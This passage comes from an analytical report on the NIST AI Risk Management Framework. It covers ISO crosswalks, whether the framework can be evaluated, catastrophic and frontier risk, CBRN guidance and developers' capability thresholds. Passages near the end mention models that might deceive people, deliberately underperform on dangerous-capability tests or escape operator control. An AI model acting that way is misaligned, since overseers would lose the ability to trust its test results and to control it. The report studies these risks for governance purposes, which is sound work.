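ISO/IEC 42001 could provide the outside check that the AI RMF lacks. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work. An independent body can audit a company against these requirements and certify it. Certified companies sometimes argue that they also follow the AI RMF, citing a crosswalk between the two documents.

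To make a crosswalk, someone takes each subcategory of the framework and looks for passages on the same subject in the other document. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST published lists the framework's subcategories on the left and the matching parts of the standard on the right. Numbers such as 7.2 refer to the standard's main clauses, and those beginning with B refer to an annex that explains how to put individual controls into practice.

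| AI RMF outcome | Match in ISO/IEC 42001 | How far the match goes |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management | 7.2 Competence | A company can meet the clause by hiring people who are already competent |
| GOVERN 1.7: the organisation can retire AI systems safely | B.6.2.6 AI system operation and monitoring | The heading covers running a system, with no mention of retiring one |
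| MEASURE 2.11: the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | B.5.4 and B.5.5, on assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society | An impact assessment could discuss bias without calculating a pass rate |

If Birch obtained a certificate, an auditor would have checked whether Birch has a process for assessing how its systems affect people. The certificate wouldn't be evidence that anyone had tested the hiring model, let alone objected to a ratio of 0.70. It might not even cover the recruitment department, because a company defines the scope of the management system it submits for audit. The company can also leave out controls if it justifies the omission. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore read its scope and the company's list of controls before turning to the crosswalk.

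The crosswalk also needs checking, because its author worked from the final draft of the standard and some rows contain mistakes. Clause 6.1.1 appears as "General" beside GOVERN 1.3 and as "Objective" beside MAP 1.5, while GOVERN 5.2 has two rows with different matches. In *Crosswalk Documents*, NIST credits Microsoft with supplying the crosswalk and cautions that listing one does not imply endorsement or mean that either text fully covers the other. NIST's rules require a crosswalk to map the framework to a resource that is free online, but ISO sells this standard, so most readers would have to pay to verify a row.

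A better crosswalk would show how strong each match is. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) does this for a large private catalogue of security controls. Its compilers record whether an element of the AI RMF falls wholly within a control or only intersects with it, and they score the strength of each match. Readers can see which matches are partial, but the scores are the compilers' judgement and are not based on examining any company.

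Governments use crosswalks between frameworks to reduce duplicate work across borders. NIST lists one from October 2023 between the AI RMF and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and another from May 2025 between AI Verify and the Generative AI Profile. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared the terminology of Japan's business guidelines with that of the AI RMF in April 2024, and the concepts in September 2024. A firm that has tested a system under AI Verify can use the Singapore crosswalk to find where the results might belong in its AI RMF records. The firm still has to decide whether the tests were good enough for its use of the system.

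### Does using it make AI systems better?

In Section 4 of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, NIST promises to develop ways of evaluating whether the framework works, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy. NIST lists this among the top priorities in its roadmap and proposes to work with experts in programme evaluation. In mid-2026 the roadmap still described that work in the future tense. The plan is narrower than the promise, because it commits NIST to collecting and evaluating insights about the framework's use, which need not include measuring harm.

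NIST also wanted case studies with information on resources, timescales and effectiveness. In its account, Workday does not report what the work cost, how long it took or whether any product became safer. In 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to develop better methods for testing AI systems. Those methods could help an organisation carry out the framework's Measure function, but they cannot by themselves show that using the framework leads to better AI systems.

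Outside researchers have made more progress on measuring practice than on measuring results. In *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), Ravit Dotan and colleagues proposed a maturity model based on the AI RMF, with a questionnaire and scoring guidelines. It gives assessors a more consistent way to judge a company than San José had for judging itself. A high score means that the company performs the recommended activities well, but assessors cannot tell from a questionnaire whether those activities prevent wrongful rejections or misdiagnoses.

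To find out whether the framework improves AI systems, a researcher would need to follow similar organisations before and after some of them applied it, and compare error rates, gaps between groups or successful appeals. Just comparing users with non-users would mislead, because careful companies are probably more likely to use the framework. Counts of reported incidents can also mislead, because a company that starts monitoring properly will discover more failures and may report more incidents even as its systems improve.

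Dotan and colleagues worried that poor implementation could make harmful practices look legitimate. The framework's design allows this, since Birch could follow it without changing its model. Filling in records also takes up hours that staff could have spent testing.

Defenders can reply that shared terms are useful even when the results are hard to measure. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a common language and structure, and Workday reports that its product, legal and privacy teams use it as a common reference point. This is believable because engineers and lawyers often mean different things by "risk" or "fair", and a numbered list lets a customer ask a supplier about MEASURE 2.11 without first explaining what a bias test is. The vocabulary has limits, however. Treasury released a separate lexicon with its financial version of the framework,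 and Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the lexicon as an attempt to fix inconsistent terminology between legal, technical and business staff.

The other argument for the framework is that it gives courts, regulators and customers a published benchmark. A firm that didn't monitor its hiring model after launch can less easily argue that nobody knew it was necessary, and has to explain why it ignored well-known advice. This is probably the framework's most practical effect so far, but it also gives companies another reason to produce documentation, since extensive records look good in court. Colorado's legislators partly anticipated this in 2024 by writing a legal defence that required a business to find and cure the violation, not just keep records.

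## Whether the framework can handle catastrophic and frontier risks

Alder and Birch could measure what their hiring model did to applicants and switch the model off. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could cause much larger harms. One might help someone make a biological weapon. If hospitals, banks and power grids all depended on the same model, its failure might disrupt them all at once.

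Version 1.0 deals directly with catastrophic risks in one passage. In section 1.2.3, NIST writes that where an AI system presents unacceptable risk, for example where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks. This is strong advice for a voluntary document. Because it covers development, it could mean halting the training of a model that nobody has used yet.

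NIST gives no test for when a catastrophic risk is "present", which leaves developers to decide how likely a disaster must be before they stop. Almost any powerful model carries some tiny chance of disaster, so a developer that took the passage literally might never train one. But waiting until disaster was nearly certain would mean stopping too late.

The passage is also easy to miss because it comes in the first half of the document and none of the 72 subcategories repeats it. A company could decide to proceed under MANAGE 1.1 and meet its own tolerance under MEASURE 2.6 without discussing catastrophe.

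### Firms set the tolerance, but others bear the loss

Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year. The developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the developer would lose money by buying it.

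Cedar can refuse the safeguard under the framework because it sets its own risk tolerance. It should still record the trillion dollars, since MAP 5 covers impacts on society as well as on the firm. Its teams should also communicate about impacts "more broadly" under GOVERN 4.2, though NIST does not specify to whom. An honest record would show that Cedar was imposing a large risk on other people, but Cedar could keep most of that record private.

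NIST notes that laws, community norms and policymakers can influence an organisation's risk tolerance. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) give firms a more selfish reason to care about a disaster for society: it could also damage their reputation and sales and expose them to lawsuits. That is true, but the example already counts those losses, which stop at $5 billion.

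### Events without precedent

Nobody could know that Cedar's chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, and Cedar has little means of estimating it. If it were 1 in a million, society's expected loss would fall to $1 million a year and the $10 million safeguard would no longer be worth buying.

The sources suggested in MAP 5.1, such as public incident reports, work reasonably well for hiring models but are much less useful for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

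NIST warns that a risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily high or low, and that failures are harder to predict in large pre-trained models than in traditional software. It also concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved.

Under the framework, organisations document the risks they cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1) and consider ways to track them (MEASURE 3.2). Under MANAGE 1.2, they then prioritise risks by impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods. NIST does not explain how to rank a risk with an enormous impact when there is no credible estimate of its likelihood, so a busy team will probably start with the risks it has numbers for.

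MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. This helps if Cedar's testers find a dangerous ability before release, but much less if Cedar learns of the ability from a disaster, since some disasters leave no chance to recover.

### Models without a single use

The Map function starts from a system's purpose, and a purpose such as screening job applications is specific enough to test. But Cedar's model might write code for a bank, tutor schoolchildren and answer chemistry questions for strangers, and Cedar won't know about most of the model's uses in advance.

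The criticism that the framework ignores unforeseen uses is only partly fair. NIST acknowledges that developers often don't know how others will use a system, and it expects organisations to anticipate risks beyond the intended use. However, when a system's stated purpose is vague, it is hard to know when MANAGE 2.4 calls for switching it off. Birch could have stated its purpose more precisely, but Cedar can hardly say more than "general assistance".

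A model's ability to provide information about dangerous pathogens is the same whether the customer is a bank or a school. A hundred separate assessments could each find a low-risk use without anyone having assessed the model's most dangerous abilities.

### No capability threshold or outside check

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits in advance to add safeguards or stop. One possible threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Version 1.0 contains no capability thresholds. NIST mentions threshold values for measures of trustworthiness, but leaves them to human judgement.

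An organisation also does not need an outside check, because its own experts can satisfy MEASURE 1.3. NIST calls for the "most thorough" risk management where people could be seriously injured or killed, but it never specifically recommends involving outsiders in those cases. This is a stronger criticism than the lack of a requirement, since the framework requires nothing.

### The case for keeping it general

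Congress asked for a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI of every kind, and most organisations that use AI will never train a frontier model. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would be useless to Alder. NIST designed the framework's profiles to hold this kind of detail, and version 1.0 already named large language models as a possible subject for a profile. A threshold based on the models of January 2023 would probably have needed replacing within a year or two.

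This is a good defence of the lack of binding limits but a weaker defence of the lack of advice. Congress did not forbid NIST from recommending a threshold. The passage on halting is already a firm recommendation in a voluntary document, and NIST could have added guidance on how to apply it without making that guidance compulsory.

### What Berkeley researchers asked for

Barrett and colleagues note that NIST's 2021 concept paper for the framework mentioned the combined risk from unlikely but very harmful events, and the need to ensure the "alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment here means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Version 1.0 has no such statement about alignment.

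The four researchers, all at UC Berkeley, assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted some. They first published it in 2022 and revised it in February 2023, just after the release of version 1.0. They also covered human rights and the reporting of risks, but three proposals bear most directly on catastrophe:

- **Misuse cases.** Developers would list ways that attackers or ordinary users could misuse a system, at every major stage from planning to retirement. They would involve security staff, and would revisit the list at least once a year.
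- **Extreme scenarios.** Risk assessments would include events that seem unlikely or that nobody can yet measure, if the consequences could be severe.
- **An impact scale.** Developers would rate harm from "very low" to "very high", on a scale adapted from NIST's own guide to assessing information security risks.

The researchers expanded the scale to include factors that could lead to catastrophe for society, including one model failing across several essential services, AI that speeds up the improvement of AI, and badly chosen goals. Their example of a bad goal is a social media feed that learns to hold people's attention by showing them extremist content.

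The scale would help with unprecedented events, because Cedar could rate the severity of a disaster without knowing its likelihood. But a "high" rating would not by itself require Cedar to stop. NIST put neither the scale nor the list of factors in version 1.0.

Researchers at the university, including the same four, also commented on the second draft. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) contains many small requests that can be compared with the final text.

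| Berkeley's request | What NIST did in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Keep the passage on halting development | Kept it, with different wording |
| Make misuse a clearer part of MAP 5.1, and possibly MAP 1.1 | Mentioned misuse in neither, but added "abuse or misuse" to the section on security |
| Cover all identified risks in MEASURE 1.1 and MANAGE 1.3, not only the most significant | Had MEASURE 1.1 cover the risks listed in Map, starting with the most significant; limited MANAGE 1.3 to high-priority risks |
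| Make clear that safety testing comes before deployment | Referred in MEASURE 2.6 to the system "to be deployed" |

NIST also adopted Berkeley's proposed language on emergent risks almost word for word. The other changes are harder to credit to Berkeley, since other commenters may have requested them too.

NIST made two changes to the halting passage after the second draft, one that made it firmer and one that made it weaker. The draft applied to "some cases" of the highest risk, and NIST dropped "some". The draft also had the halt last until the organisation could sufficiently *mitigate* the risks. NIST replaced "mitigated" with "managed", and MANAGE 1.3 lists accepting a risk as one possible response. Cedar could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by accepting it. That would be a perverse reading of a passage about unacceptable risk, but it would have been harder to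 argue under the earlier wording.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Three concern content: dangerous, violent or hateful material; obscene or abusive material; and confabulation, meaning confidently worded false statements. The others are data privacy, environmental impacts, bias, over-reliance on AI, the integrity of public information, information security, intellectual property, poorly vetted components from suppliers, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

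CBRN is the risk most clearly linked to catastrophe. In the draft, NIST called it "CBRN Information" and defined it as easier access to harmful information. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) criticises this definition as both too broad and too narrow. It would cover general facts about anthrax, which add little real danger, but not a robotic laboratory that could build a pathogen by itself without giving anyone information.

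The center also objected to the draft's suggested actions. Those it cited concerned training data, such as keeping CBRN information out and checking for any that remained. It wanted further actions for training, deployment and the period after release, and separate treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

NIST partly agreed. It renamed the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and added design capabilities to the definition, but kept the four kinds of weapon together. The final suggestions under GOVERN 1.3 include a plan, made before developing a highly capable model, to test it periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber abilities, and a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. These are closer to what a frontier developer needs than anything in version 1.0, but the developer still has to decide which test result is unacceptable.

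Part of the disagreement was about how to read the evidence. NIST wrote that language models had given minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, citing research that included a study by OpenAI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that experts with access to GPT-4 had scored higher on all five accuracy measures in that study, although the gains were not statistically significant. This result leaves open whether the model helped. The models in the studies NIST cited are also long out of date.

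The profile's biggest limit is that NIST chose to cover only risks with existing empirical evidence, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This choice is reasonable because guidance based on guesses could waste a great deal of effort. But if the first clear evidence of a risk could be the catastrophe itself, the rule excludes that risk when guidance would be most useful. Testing what models can do would help, since tests can provide evidence before anyone is hurt. NIST said it might add risks in later updates.

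None of the 12 risks is specifically about an AI system escaping its operator's control. NIST has since addressed that risk in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), written with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break through controls without being instructed to, including during training and testing. Its introduction cites NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident response guide as foundations, but not the AI RMF.

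### Berkeley's profile for general-purpose models

Berkeley researchers wrote a more demanding profile of their own. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models. Version 1.1, from January 2025, keeps NIST's numbering but makes several steps the minimum for anyone who claims to use the profile.

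Under MAP 1.5, developers set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks, and the researchers quote NIST's passage on halting development and deployment as an example. This makes a recommendation that NIST left outside its 72 outcomes part of a numbered step. Under MAP 1.1, developers identify foreseeable misuse, including help with weapons. Under MAP 5.1, they consider whether the model could deceive people or escape human control, and whether it might deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Assessing the model itself as well as each use largely deals with the problem of context.

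Developers should also track important risks that they cannot yet measure, and have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities. The suggested controls include independent audits, scaling a model up in small steps, and releasing it in stages. GOVERN 2.1 makes organisations responsible for the tasks they have the information or ability to do, especially where they have much more of either than others in the supply chain. Cedar therefore could not leave all testing for weapons risks to the bank that bought its model.

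The team published a separate retrospective test that applied draft guidance to foundation models. Such a test can show whether the instructions are clear enough to follow, but not whether using them would have led a developer to delay a release or make a model safer.

The profile is still voluntary, and Cedar would set its own thresholds. The researchers' Tech Policy Press article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, recognises that better guidance is not enough. It also calls for mandatory standards for developers of these models, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

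The profile has also needed expanding. Its version 1.1 listed AI agents as a subject for future work, and in February 2026 a Berkeley team released a separate 67-page profile for them. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the team argues that methods centred on models cannot adequately address systems that make independent decisions. The official revision of AI RMF 1.0 may not help, because the White House instructions summarised on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page concern removing references to certain subjects, not adding thresholds.

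### Thresholds in a developer's own policy

Some frontier developers have set the thresholds that NIST left out. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger security and stricter safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so a different version may apply to newer models.

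A policy like this is much more specific than the halting passage. It names a dangerous capability and the response to it before the test results arrive, which makes it harder for the company to choose a convenient limit afterwards. Outsiders can also compare the company's conduct with its promises.

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, its chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold. The company could consult outside experts, but it wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and could change the policy later. If Cedar copied this arrangement, it would have a clearer limit, but the people applying that limit would still work for a firm that could lose at most $5 billion from a trillion-dollar disaster.
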